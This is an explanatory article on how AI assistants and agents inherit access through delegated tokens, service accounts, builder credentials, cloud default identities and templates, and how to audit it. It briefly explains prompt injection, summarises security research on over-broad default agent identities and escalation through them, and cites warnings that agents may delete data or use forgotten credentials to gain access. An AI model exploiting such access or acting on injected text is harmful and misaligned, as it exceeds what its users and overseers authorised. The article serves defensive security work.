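# Privilege inheritance in AI deployments: how assistants and agents acquire access, and how to record and audit it

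## How an AI deployment gets permission to act

An AI assistant that reads email or looks up payments needs permission in the mail or payments system. It usually gets this by using permission that someone already gave to an employee or another program. This is called privilege inheritance, which means that a deployment acquires access from a grant someone made to another principal or to a template, without a separate decision about that deployment. A deployment is one AI assistant or agent installed for a particular purpose, with its model, tools, credentials and set of users. A principal is any person, program or organisation that can hold permissions and answer for using them. A grant is a recorded decision that a principal may perform certain actions on certain resources. A template is a ready-made configuration that people copy when they set up a new assistant.

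At a hypothetical company, a finance manager built an invoice assistant for the accounts department. Thirty clerks use it to find out what the company owes, to whom, and why a payment is late. Its mail tool reads the signed-in clerk's mailbox, using access that the clerk has delegated to it. Its database tool queries the finance database through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Its document tool searches the company's document store with credentials that the finance manager stored while building the assistant. The assistant therefore relies on three sets of permissions, and nobody made a decision about the assistant itself when granting any of them.

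### From text to action

A language model produces only text, so a separate program has to carry out actions such as opening a mailbox or querying a database. The program's developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the matching operation and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement, with the code running "on the application side". Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own machines, but a program outside the model still carries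 out the operation.

The program therefore holds the permissions. When a tool needs to access another system, the program sends a request to that system's API (application programming interface, the means by which other programs interact with it). The request includes a credential, a piece of data that proves who is making the request or what they may do. The model does not need the credential. According to Anthropic, the model receives only the tool's description and any result the program returns.

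Suppose a clerk wants to know whether the company has paid a supplier's latest invoice.

1. The clerk, who has signed in to the assistant with a company account, types the question.
2. The program sends the model the question, the instructions that the finance manager wrote, and the descriptions of the three tools.
3. The model responds with a tool call: the name of the database tool, with the supplier's name as its argument. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
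4. The program fetches the service account's credential from storage, turns the tool call into an API request, attaches the credential and sends the request to the finance database.
5. The database checks the credential, matches it to the service account, looks up whether that account may read payment records, and runs the query.
6. The program adds the resulting rows to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again. The model writes a sentence saying that the payment went out, and the program displays it to the clerk.

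The tool call was only text until it became an API request, which ran with the service account's permissions. The clerk's own permissions in the finance database, if any, did not affect the result, so any of the other clerks who typed the same question would have got the same rows.

### Principals, grants and credentials

A principal is the entity that receives permissions, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The clerks and the finance manager are principals, and the service account stands for another. The invoice assistant could also be one, but none of the three systems has an account in its name. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for a principal shared by several people. The service account has in effect become one, so a log entry that names only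 that account could refer to any of the thirty clerks.

Authentication establishes which principal a request comes from, and authorization determines whether that principal may take the requested action. People often confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the action it is about to take. An administrator can grant permissions individually or through a role, which is a named bundle of permissions such as "accounts clerk". Everyone who has the role gets all its permissions, including any added later.

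An API key is a secret string that a program presents to identify itself. The receiving system cannot distinguish the intended program from a thief with a copy of the key. A token is a digital credential, usually short-lived, that a program presents to an API to show what it may do. Many tokens also work for whoever holds them, but a token can carry limits. The most common limit is the scope, a label that restricts which kinds of action the token allows. A read-only mail scope, for example, lets the invoice assistant read a clerk's messages but not send any. Scopes are coarse, however, and Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope for sending email that specifies neither the recipient nor the task for which the user wanted the email sent.

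The enforcement point is the component outside the model that allows or refuses each request. In the example, it is the finance database, and the program around the model could be a second one if its developer wrote a check into it. The model itself is not an enforcement point. The finance manager can instruct the assistant to discuss only the suppliers a clerk is responsible for, and the model will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but no component refuses the request when it doesn't. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision. In their words, "the model proposes", and the surrounding system still has to identify the principals, make the decision, and enforce it.

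### How a program obtains a token

OAuth is a widely used standard that gives an application limited access to a user's data without revealing the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out to replace the practice of giving applications the password itself. An application with the password had all of the user's access for as long as the password lasted, and the user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others. Under OAuth, the application sends the user to an authorization server trusted by the system that holds the data. The user signs in there and approves the request, and the server issues the application an access token with a set scope and lifetime. The application then presents the token to the system that holds the data. Hardt uses the example of a printing service that fetches a customer's pictures from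 a photo-sharing site; the invoice assistant's mail tool gets access to a clerk's mailbox in the same way. A program can also obtain a token in its own name, without any user, if someone has arranged this with the authorization server beforehand. The revision now in draft, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), keeps this design and says that scopes are intended to give the application fewer privileges than the user who approved it.

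Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and data, and the AI application connects to it as a client. Developers now download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth.

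### Least privilege and complete mediation

The idea that a program should have less access than its user could give it is much older than OAuth. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first section of their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, two of which apply directly to inherited access.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or an error, which can spread only as far as the privileges do. Saltzer and Schroeder added that it also helps auditors, because fewer programs could be responsible for a suspected misuse of a privilege.

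To apply the rule of least privilege, somebody has to be able to say what the job is. That is easy for a program that prints payslips. But the invoice assistant's job depends on what thirty clerks will type next month, which the finance manager cannot write down in advance. Nobody has settled how to apply the rule in such a case. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The easy answer is to allow everything a clerk might conceivably need. Inheritance makes this easier still, because the permissions already exist and nobody has to draw up a list.

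Under the other principle, complete mediation, "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded from this that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also concluded that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

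As Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorization server evaluates access policies only when it creates a token; if the token itself represents the permissions, the system holding the data only has to confirm that the token is valid. This is fast, and it spares every system from keeping its own copy of the policies. But if a clerk moves to another department at noon, the assistant may still have a token from that morning, which keeps the clerk's old permissions until it expires or someone revokes it. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but don't eliminate it.

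The other consequence is harder to satisfy. The finance database checks every query from the invoice assistant, so it provides complete mediation in the literal sense, but it checks only the service account. The request includes no information about the clerk whose question prompted it, so the database can't apply the clerk's own limits.

### Why an agent is not an ordinary program

Programs ran on service accounts and stored credentials long before language models existed, and many of those accounts had more permissions than they needed. With an ordinary program, the extra permissions often do little harm. A reviewer can read the source code of a payslip program and list the requests it can make. If its account can also delete employee records, that is bad practice, but the program has no code that deletes anything, so the permission goes unused unless someone alters the program, breaks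 into it or steals its credential.

An agent selects a tool and fills in the arguments at run time, based on text, rather than following a list of calls fixed in advance. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources its developers fixed beforehand, with an agent, which turns goals into calls and lets the output of one tool influence the next. A single sentence in the agent's input can therefore lead it to use a permission that the payslip program would never use. How much of the service account's access is exposed depends on the tools. A database tool that accepts only an invoice number exposes much less than one that accepts any query the model writes, even if both use the same account.

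An agent can also gain tools after someone has approved it. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that has approval to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments, so it can do more even though nobody has deployed new code. A study they cite found 177,436 agent tools that developers had created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share built to take actions.

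An agent can also be steered by text that does not come from its user. In prompt injection, a model follows text in a document, email or tool output as if it were an instruction from its user. This is hard to prevent because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, as the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains. When a clerk asks the invoice assistant to summarise a supplier's email, the supplier's words enter the same stream of text as the clerk's, and the model that reads them can also call the database and document tools.

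Permissions can be a weaker safeguard when an assistant inherits them, because whoever granted them had a different holder in mind. The company gave the finance manager access to parts of the document store because of the manager's job, and it relied on the manager's discretion about what to look up and whom to tell. A service account suits a program whose queries somebody can read before it runs. The invoice assistant uses both the manager's permissions and the service account's, and what it does with them depends on the text the model is given at the time, some of which comes from people outside the company.

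## Access inherited from a user

Of the invoice assistant's three tools, only the mail tool gets its permissions from the person using it. An agent can inherit access from its user in three ways. The user can give it a password, a signed-in session or a key. The user can run it on their own computer, under their own operating-system account. Or an authorization server can issue it a token to act on the user's behalf, which is called delegated access. These methods give the agent different amounts of access, though people often describe all three as the agent "acting as the user". The receiving system can't always detect that an agent is involved.

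*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates a user, it has the user's rights within some defined context, and the receiving system can't distinguish it from the user. When a user delegates to an agent, the agent keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can identify it as the user's representative. The difference is in identity, not the amount of access. An impersonation token restricted to a few actions, a short period or even a single use will still leave a misleading log, while an agent with a clearly marked delegation token can still have far too much access.

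### Passwords, sessions and keys

Suppose a clerk wants an agent to download statements from a supplier's web portal. The quickest way is to type the portal password into the chat. When the agent signs in, the portal logs an ordinary sign-in by the clerk. The agent can then do anything on the portal that the clerk can, including placing orders and changing the password, and only the model's own behavior limits it further.

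*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 27 August, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field, and doesn't measure how many users do this. Its main objection to the practice is the loss of accountability. If an agent using a clerk's login places a wrong order, the portal's log doesn't show whether the clerk or the agent placed it. This matters most in areas such as finance and health, which need non-repudiation, meaning strong enough evidence that people can't later deny what they did.

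An agent can also ask the user for the password itself. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent request more input partway through a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to collect credentials, although MCP's rules warn against this.

An agent can use a signed-in session without the user sharing a password. A website keeps the browser signed in after the user enters the password, so an agent that controls the browser can use the site as that user. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that such agents bypass the authorization controls built into APIs. No scope restricts them, because the website gives them access to everything the signed-in user may use.

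An API key works for whoever holds it. In its post, NIST adds that these keys give broad access to a service and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends tokens that expire soon and work for only one receiving system. It also suggests Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret held by the program using it, so a thief needs more than a copy of the token. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

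When a clerk leaves, the company can disable the clerk's account in its own directory, and any agent using that account's password can no longer sign in. But the clerk's password for the supplier's portal works until someone changes it or closes that account. Many API keys also keep working after the directory account is disabled. Microsoft warns that an agent using a key bypasses the company's identity service, so the company can't rely on that service to cut the agent off.

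### Agents on the user's own computer

A clerk might instead install an agent on a work laptop to turn invoice files into spreadsheets. An operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the account that started it, so the agent can open every file the clerk can, including files unrelated to invoices. It may also find credentials that other programs have left on the laptop, such as a key in a settings file. The clerk hasn't deliberately granted any of this access, but it may be more than a single password would have given the agent.

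The laptop's own log may record which program opened a file, but a remote system that the agent reaches through the clerk's session identifies only the clerk. NIST warns that such an agent has broad access and can impersonate the user. Companies also find it hard to keep a central register of agents that employees install themselves.

NIST nevertheless expects people to keep using local agents, which are convenient. It suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can run code but reach only a limited set of files and systems. The sandbox serves as an enforcement point. Without a sandbox, the operating system still checks each request to open a file, but only against what the clerk's account is allowed to do.

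When the clerk leaves, the company takes back the laptop and disables the account, which normally stops the agent too. But any separate keys the agent found or saved will keep working until someone revokes them.

### Delegated access, step by step

NIST argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Token exchange makes this possible while still applying the user's permissions. The invoice assistant needs an exchange because the token that a clerk gets by signing in works only for the assistant, and the mail system would reject it. Under the procedure that Jones and colleagues define, the assistant trades that token for another one:

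1. The clerk signs in, and the authorization server issues a token for use with the invoice assistant. In the exchange, this is the subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf the assistant will act.
2. The assistant's program sends the subject token to the authorization server along with an actor token, which identifies the assistant. It asks for a token that can read mail in the mail system.
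3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this clerk. The subject token can include a `may_act` claim, which names a party that has permission to do so. A claim is a named piece of information inside a token.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token for the mail system. The clerk is still the subject, and an `act` claim names the assistant as the actor.
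5. The program presents the new token to the mail system, which checks it and returns the clerk's messages.

The actor token is optional. If the program leaves it out, the server can't issue a delegation token, and the result is impersonation. The two kinds of token might contain the following claims once decoded:

| Claim | Meaning | Delegation token | Impersonation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The user whose permissions apply | `clerk-17` | `clerk-17` |
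| `act` | The party acting for that user | `{"sub": "invoice-assistant"}` | absent |
| `aud` | The system that should accept the token | `mail-system` | `mail-system` |
| `scope` | The kinds of action allowed | `mail.read` | `mail.read` |
| `exp` | The time at which the token expires | `14:30` | `14:30` |

Both tokens give access to the same messages. With the delegation token, however, the mail system can log that the assistant read a message for the clerk, and it can refuse the assistant while still admitting the clerk. It can do neither with the impersonation token in the table. Some impersonation tokens, unlike this one, have a `client_id` claim that identifies the program that requested them.

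An `act` claim helps an investigator only if the authorization server includes it and the mail system logs it. Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether to include it, even when the program supplies an actor token. Systems may also represent the actor differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed addition to OAuth, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. A token can record a chain of several agents by nesting one `act` claim inside another.

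Access can be called "delegated" even when the clerk didn't decide to give it to the assistant. Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* explains that an administrator can consent on behalf of everyone in an organisation, after which users no longer have to consent themselves. The assistant could then read the mail of any clerk who signed in to it, even though none of the thirty had approved this.

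### What delegated access allows

An agent with delegated access can do only what both the user and the application have permission to do. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes this as an intersection, which can be written as:

**delegated authority = user's permissions ∩ scopes granted to the application**

Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* states that a request made on a user's behalf fails if either the assistant or the user lacks the necessary permission. An assistant with a read-only mail scope can't send or delete mail, even for a clerk who may do both. Even with a scope for approving payments, it can't approve one for a clerk who has no right to do so.

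Scope names can be misleading as a result. In Microsoft's example, an application with the scope `Files.Read.All` acts for a user called Tom. It can read only the files that Tom can already read, not all the organisation's files. These may still be many, since they include files he owns, files people have shared with him or his teams, and files his role lets him see.

An assistant's delegated access depends partly on the user's permissions, so it differs for each of the thirty clerks and changes when a clerk's permissions change. If a manager adds a clerk to the payroll group, any assistant with a broad file scope can soon read payroll files when it acts for that clerk.

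### Why policies aimed at agents can miss delegated access

Many companies manage accounts through Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. Its Conditional Access policies set the conditions for issuing a token, such as a second proof of identity at sign-in. Administrators can apply some of these policies to agents, for example to block those that Microsoft's risk detection has flagged.

Such a policy doesn't cover the invoice assistant's mail tool, though an administrator could easily assume it does. According to Microsoft, policies for agents apply when an agent uses its own identity, not when it acts on behalf of a user. Microsoft calls delegated access the on-behalf-of flow and describes it as the most common way for agents to get access. The token's subject in this flow is the user, so Microsoft applies the policies that target users and groups. If the risk detection flagged the invoice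 assistant, the policy would stop it from getting tokens in its own name, but not from getting tokens to read the clerks' mail.

This also makes the agent's activity harder to find. Microsoft lists these events under non-interactive user sign-ins, so an administrator who checks only the sign-ins of agent identities will miss them. The tokens do identify the calling agent, but the administrator has to know to look in the users' records.

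Entra ID evaluates user policies at each token exchange, so a company that requires a second proof of identity from its clerks can apply the same requirement when the assistant acts for them. Using a policy that targets the clerk to stop the assistant may also lock the clerk out of the mail system. Withdrawing the assistant's mail scope is more precise because it removes the assistant's access to the mailbox and leaves the clerk's in place, although a token the assistant already has may work until it expires.

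### Does the user's access make a safe limit?

The main argument for letting an agent inherit its user's access is that the agent can then do no more than the user can. Delegated access has this advantage over a service account because the mail system identifies the clerk the assistant is acting for and applies that clerk's limits, such as restrictions on what the clerk may read. The company doesn't have to write a separate list of permissions for the assistant.

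Inheriting a user's access works when an agent serves one user at a time. If five clerks share a chat channel with the assistant, it could use one clerk's permissions to retrieve information and show it to the other four, who may not be allowed to see it. South says OAuth's designers had individual users in mind, and that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions.

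Even with a single user, the limit can be very high, because people often have much more access than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with the data-security company Cyera, reports that 96% of permissions were unused. It covered 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. These are vendor data, since Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions and Cyera also sells products in this area.

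The figure depends on what the study counted as a permission. An earlier version of Oso's report defines a permission as one kind of action on one type of resource, such as reading sales records. Someone who is allowed to read 500 records and reads only one counts as having used the permission, so the figure can understate how much access goes unused. The study measured individual records separately and found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. It also found that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

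The 96% figure probably overstates the unused access an agent inherits when it helps someone with their regular work. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Those active workers left 83% of their permissions unused, which is the better figure for an assistant whose user already works in the system. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 4% of workers used 17% of their permissions, and all workers had the same number, about 0.7% of all permissions would be used, not 4%. Active workers may have more permissions than the rest, or the averages may cover different sets of applications.

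An unused permission may still be necessary. An accountant may need a permission only when closing the books at the end of the year, and most 90-day periods would miss it. The companies in Oso's study, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), had already invested in tools for managing access. The study suggests that the average company is almost certainly worse, but it has no data on such companies.

The study didn't measure what agents do with inherited access, but an agent can use access its user never touches. A clerk may have ten years of old email and no time or reason to look through it, but the assistant can search all of it to answer one question. Oso predicts in its announcement that agents "will exercise every capability available to them". That is too strong, because the invoice assistant's mail tool can only read, so the assistant can't use it to delete a clerk's messages even if the clerk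 may delete them.

An agent that can also change things is a greater risk. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may try several ways of reaching a goal, use unexpected tools or data, and delete whole datasets or codebases by mistake. They may also find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. If that credential belongs to someone else, the user's permissions no longer limit the agent.

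Companies therefore need to narrow the scopes as well. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program ask for more specific permissions than an ordinary scope can express. Someone still has to predict what the agent will need. The alternative is to ask the user every time, which South warns leads to careless approvals. The user's own access is a reasonable upper limit for an assistant, but a company that sets no tighter limit will usually have given it far more access than its job requires.

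### A nightly task for someone who has changed jobs

Suppose a clerk sets up the invoice assistant to search the accounts department's shared mailbox at two every morning and prepare a list of overdue invoices for the team. A few months later, the clerk moves to payroll. The clerk's account stays open, and nobody remembers the task.

The clerk is asleep when the task runs, and an access token from the previous day will probably have expired. The program therefore keeps a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without the clerk present. Jones and colleagues allow an authorization server to issue one when a program needs access after the user leaves. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* also says agents can use refresh tokens for background work.

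If the company removes the clerk's access to the accounts mailbox, the task fails, and somebody may be tempted to restore the access to get the list back. If it leaves the old permissions in place, the assistant will keep reading the mailbox on the authority of someone who no longer works in accounts. According to Oso, companies often grant permissions for a particular need and never revoke them. The move could also give a task more access. If the clerk had set the task up to search every file they could open, it would now search payroll files too, and the accounts team would still receive the results.

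The mail system's log may show only that the clerk read the mailbox at two in the morning. If the token included an `act` claim, the log could also identify the assistant. Neither entry would show that the clerk requested the work months earlier, while in a different job.

Revoking the token from the clerk's original sign-in may not stop the task. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first doesn't automatically revoke the second. The company has a better chance of stopping the task when the program next uses its refresh token, because Microsoft evaluates Conditional Access policies again then. Those policies can consider a change in the clerk's status, but they don't check whether anyone still needs the list. If the clerk had left the company, disabling the account would normally have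 made the next refresh fail.

Delegated access would still make sense for a personal task, such as summarising the clerk's own mail each morning, provided that the approval had an end date. The list of overdue invoices, however, belongs to the accounts department, regardless of who works there. Microsoft says scheduled agents with no signed-in user can act under their own identity, which is called app-only access. The agent would then be the subject of the token, policies for agents would apply to it, and the clerk's move to payroll wouldn't affect the task. But no user's permissions would limit the agent, so someone would have to decide what it may read.

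## Access inherited from a service account, a builder or a template

The invoice assistant's mail tool finds different messages for each clerk, but its database and document tools give every clerk the same access. The only limits on that access are those on the service account, the finance manager's account and the tools themselves. An agent can also get its access from a template, sometimes through a grant that an administrator made before the agent existed.

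### Agents added to existing applications

An agent added to an existing application normally runs as that application, so it can use the application's service account, API keys and old OAuth grants. These typically include a service account created for one integration and now used by six, database passwords that nobody has read since the last migration, and grants to suppliers whose contracts have ended, according to *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, an October 2026 post by Convective, a consultancy that maintains old software.

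Convective, which sells this kind of review, doesn't say how many systems it has examined. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance paper on non-human identities, meaning the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses. The paper reports that only 20% of organisations have a formal process for revoking API keys, and that 47% of non-human identities had gone unchanged for more than a year.

Convective concludes that a team's document about what its new agent may do describes only what the team intends, because the agent can reach whatever the application can. This is right for an agent that can run code inside the application, since it may be able to read every credential stored there. The claim is too strong for an agent with a few narrow tools, because those tools prevent the model from using most of the application's permissions. But the next developer who adds a tool may expose those permissions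 without requesting new access.

Controls that come with a commercial agent may not cover agents that a company builds itself. In September 2026, GitHub let administrators block certain commands, file edits and network connections by its Copilot agent, or require approval for them. As Convective points out, those rules cover only the sessions that GitHub's own products run. They don't apply to an agent that a company has built into its billing system and that sends requests under that system's identity.

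The company could instead give the invoice assistant a new service account that can read only payment records. The finance database still couldn't tell the thirty clerks apart, but a mistake by the assistant would no longer put the older program's permissions at risk, and the log would distinguish the two programs. If the old account has to stay, Convective recommends that any credential nobody can justify be revoked before the agent goes live, while breakages are still easy to trace.

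### Default identities in cloud services

An agent that a developer builds from scratch can also inherit too much access. An agent hosted by a cloud provider needs an identity before it can do anything, and if the developer doesn't choose one, the provider may supply a default. Security researchers found that the defaults at Google and Amazon gave agents much more access than they needed.

Google Cloud's Vertex AI, since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, ran agents by default as a "service agent", a service account that Google creates and manages. In *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described deploying a test agent that revealed its own credentials. Those credentials could read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project, Google's container for a customer's cloud resources. A developer who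 wanted an agent to answer questions about one folder of manuals would also have given it read access to every other file stored in the project's buckets.

The token's scopes were even wider and covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. But the test agent couldn't read anyone's mail because it also needed a permission in those services that Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 still objected to the scopes because customers couldn't edit them. If an administrator later granted the missing permission, the scopes wouldn't restrict the agent's access.

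Unit 42 built its agent to misbehave, so its test shows what the default identity could access but not how an outsider would get hold of it. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had already looked at who else could use that identity. In *Double Agent*, they found that a user allowed to update an agent could change its code and so gain the service agent's access. That user could then read the agent's chat sessions, its stored memories and the project's storage buckets without any storage permissions of their own. In a related Google service for large computing jobs, a user with a supposedly read-only role could obtain a token that also allowed writing to stored data.

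Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account. The default remains available. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that an agent set up with service accounts runs as either Google's service agent or a custom account, and can access everything that account can.

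Google now also offers a separate identity for each agent. By default, an agent with one can reach only its own logs, sessions and memories, and an administrator has to grant any other access. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* adds that the identity's tokens normally work only from the environment where the agent runs, so a stolen token is of little use. When the agent acts for a user, the logs show both.

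An agent with its own identity can still inherit access. An administrator can grant a role to all the agents in a project or organisation before anyone has deployed them. Google Cloud suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, but granting access to data one agent at a time. Granting data access to all the agents at once would recreate the problem of the default service agent.

Agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bedrock AgentCore run under an execution role, an identity whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the service's starter toolkit creates this role automatically if the developer doesn't name an existing one. Unit 42 found that the automatic role covered resources throughout the customer's AWS account. An agent with this role could call any other agent in the account and download its packaged software. It could also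 run code through tools whose own permissions might exceed the agent's.

The role also let an agent read and alter the memories of all the other agents, including what users had told them. The agent first needed the identifier of the other agent's memory, which is hard to guess, but Unit 42 found such an identifier in the packaged software that the same role could download. A reviewer who looked only at the memory permission might have thought the identifier was adequate protection.

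Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatic roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation. Neither of Unit 42's reports describes an attack on a real customer.

There is a reasonable argument for broad defaults, since they let a developer try out an agent in minutes and the provider doesn't know what the agent is for. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* notes that no single least-privilege policy would suit every project the company's newer deployment tool handles. But this doesn't explain the starter toolkit's broad role, because the toolkit created the agent's memory and software repository itself and so had the information to limit the role to those two resources. A broad role also remains in place when a trial becomes a product, unless the developer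 remembers to replace it.

AWS now recommends the newer tool for new projects. The sample execution role in AWS's current documentation gives an agent no access to other agents' memories, but it still lets the agent fetch packaged software from every repository the account has in the same region. For production, AWS gives an example that limits this access to the agent's own repository. AWS also recommends a permissions boundary, which caps what an agent's role can do even if someone later widens the role.

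### The builder's credentials

The finance manager saved personal credentials in the invoice assistant's document tool. Similarly, AWS says professional developers often run agents with their own administrator credentials.

The document store treats every search the assistant makes as the finance manager's. A clerk can ask the assistant about a supplier and receive a passage from a file that only managers may open. The store's log lists the manager as the reader, even when the manager is on holiday. The assistant's access also changes whenever the manager's does. If the manager joins a redundancy planning committee and gains access to its folder, thirty clerks can search that folder through the assistant from the same day, though nobody has changed the assistant. If the manager leaves and the company closes the account, the document tool normally stops working.

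Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets an agent's builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, choose whose credentials a tool will use. With end-user credentials, each person signs in to the connected service with their own account, and the service applies that person's permissions. With maker-provided credentials, the agent uses the maker's account for everyone. Microsoft warns that this can lead to "oversharing", because users may retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account allows.

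In Copilot Studio, connectors, which link an agent to other services, and automated workflows use the end user's credentials by default. If a maker switches a tool to maker-provided credentials, an automatic security scan shows a warning before the maker publishes the agent. Microsoft lists two other changes that trigger a warning: sharing the agent with everyone in the organisation, and letting people use it without signing in. Either change would be much more serious if the agent also used the maker's credentials. If such an agent required no sign-in, anyone with the link could use the maker's access.

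The maker can publish despite the warning, and makers can't always judge it. The finance manager knows which documents are confidential but may not realise that the choice of credentials decides who can read them. Administrators can therefore remove the choice. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio, this control was due to become generally available on 25 August 2026 and is off by default. End-user credentials are preselected for a new tool, but makers can choose either kind unless an administrator turns the control on.

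The block affects existing agents as well as new ones. Microsoft warns that every tool of every agent in the affected environment switches to end-user credentials at once, and that users must then sign in to the connected services. The block also covers stored API keys. An agent that runs on a schedule or in response to an event will fail, because no user is there to sign in.

If the company built the invoice assistant in Copilot Studio and turned on the block, some clerks would probably complain that the assistant could no longer find certain documents. The company can give direct access to any who need those documents for their work. Others will have been reading files they were not supposed to see. A scheduled agent, such as one that runs a nightly task, would need app-only access instead, and an administrator who applies the block without first finding these agents will probably be pressed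 to lift it.

Using a builder's credential is reasonable when it gives users only what they could properly get for themselves. Microsoft recommends it for low-risk uses, giving the examples of checking a weather forecast and finding a support team's phone number by postcode. The same reasoning would cover a public list of exchange rates in the invoice assistant, since making every clerk register with the rate provider wouldn't protect anyone.

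The arrangement can be unsafe even when the data is public. If the exchange rates were in a spreadsheet in the finance manager's own document store, the credential that opened the spreadsheet would also open everything else the manager could read. The company would have to limit the tool to that one file or create an account with access to nothing else. The tool should also be read-only, because if thirty clerks edited a file through the manager's account, the log would record every edit under the manager's name.

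### How a template passes on permissions

Suppose the company now wants a separate invoice assistant for each of its four regional offices. Setting up each one by hand would require the same approvals four times. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra ID that manages identities for agents, lets the company use a template instead.

The developer creates an agent identity blueprint, which holds the settings and credentials for all four assistants. When someone adds the blueprint to the company's Entra directory, Entra creates a blueprint principal to represent it there. Each assistant then gets an agent identity, the account it uses to reach other systems. Microsoft requires every agent identity to come from a blueprint.

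An agent identity inherits a permission only if the developer has marked the API as inheritable on the blueprint and an administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint principal. The agent may also have permissions that an administrator granted to it directly. Entra combines the two sets whenever it issues a token:

**agent's permissions = direct grants ∪ (grants to the blueprint principal ∩ permissions marked as inheritable)**

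For the four assistants, this could work out as follows:

| Permission | Granted to the blueprint principal? | Inheritable? | Granted directly? | Assistants that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staff profiles | Yes | Yes | No | All four, and any created later |
| Read document sites | Yes | No | No | None |
| Read the payments archive | No | No | Northern office only | Northern office only |

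These permissions can be delegated or app-only. If an inherited permission is app-only, each of the four assistants could use it in full for any clerk who asked.

According to Microsoft, an inherited grant applies to "all present and future agent identities" that the company creates from the blueprint. If the company opens a fifth office next year, that office's assistant will be able to read staff profiles from its first day. The administrator who approved this access may have left by then, and may not have known that a fifth office was planned.

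A reviewer could easily miss inherited access. Microsoft states that inherited permissions don't appear on an agent identity in the Entra admin centre or in Microsoft Graph, the API through which other programs read the directory. They appear only in the token when the agent runs. The northern assistant's entry would therefore list the payments archive but not the staff profiles. Anyone reviewing or documenting the agent's access has to know that this entry is incomplete. They can then work out the missing permissions by comparing the blueprint's settings with the grants to its principal.

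An administrator who approves a blueprint may not see every permission its agents will later receive. The developer declares the permissions the agents need in a list called required resource access, which administrators see when they decide whether to approve the blueprint. But a program can later request a permission that isn't on the list. If an administrator approves the request and the API is inheritable, all the blueprint's agents receive the new permission.

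### Can agents inherit individual permissions?

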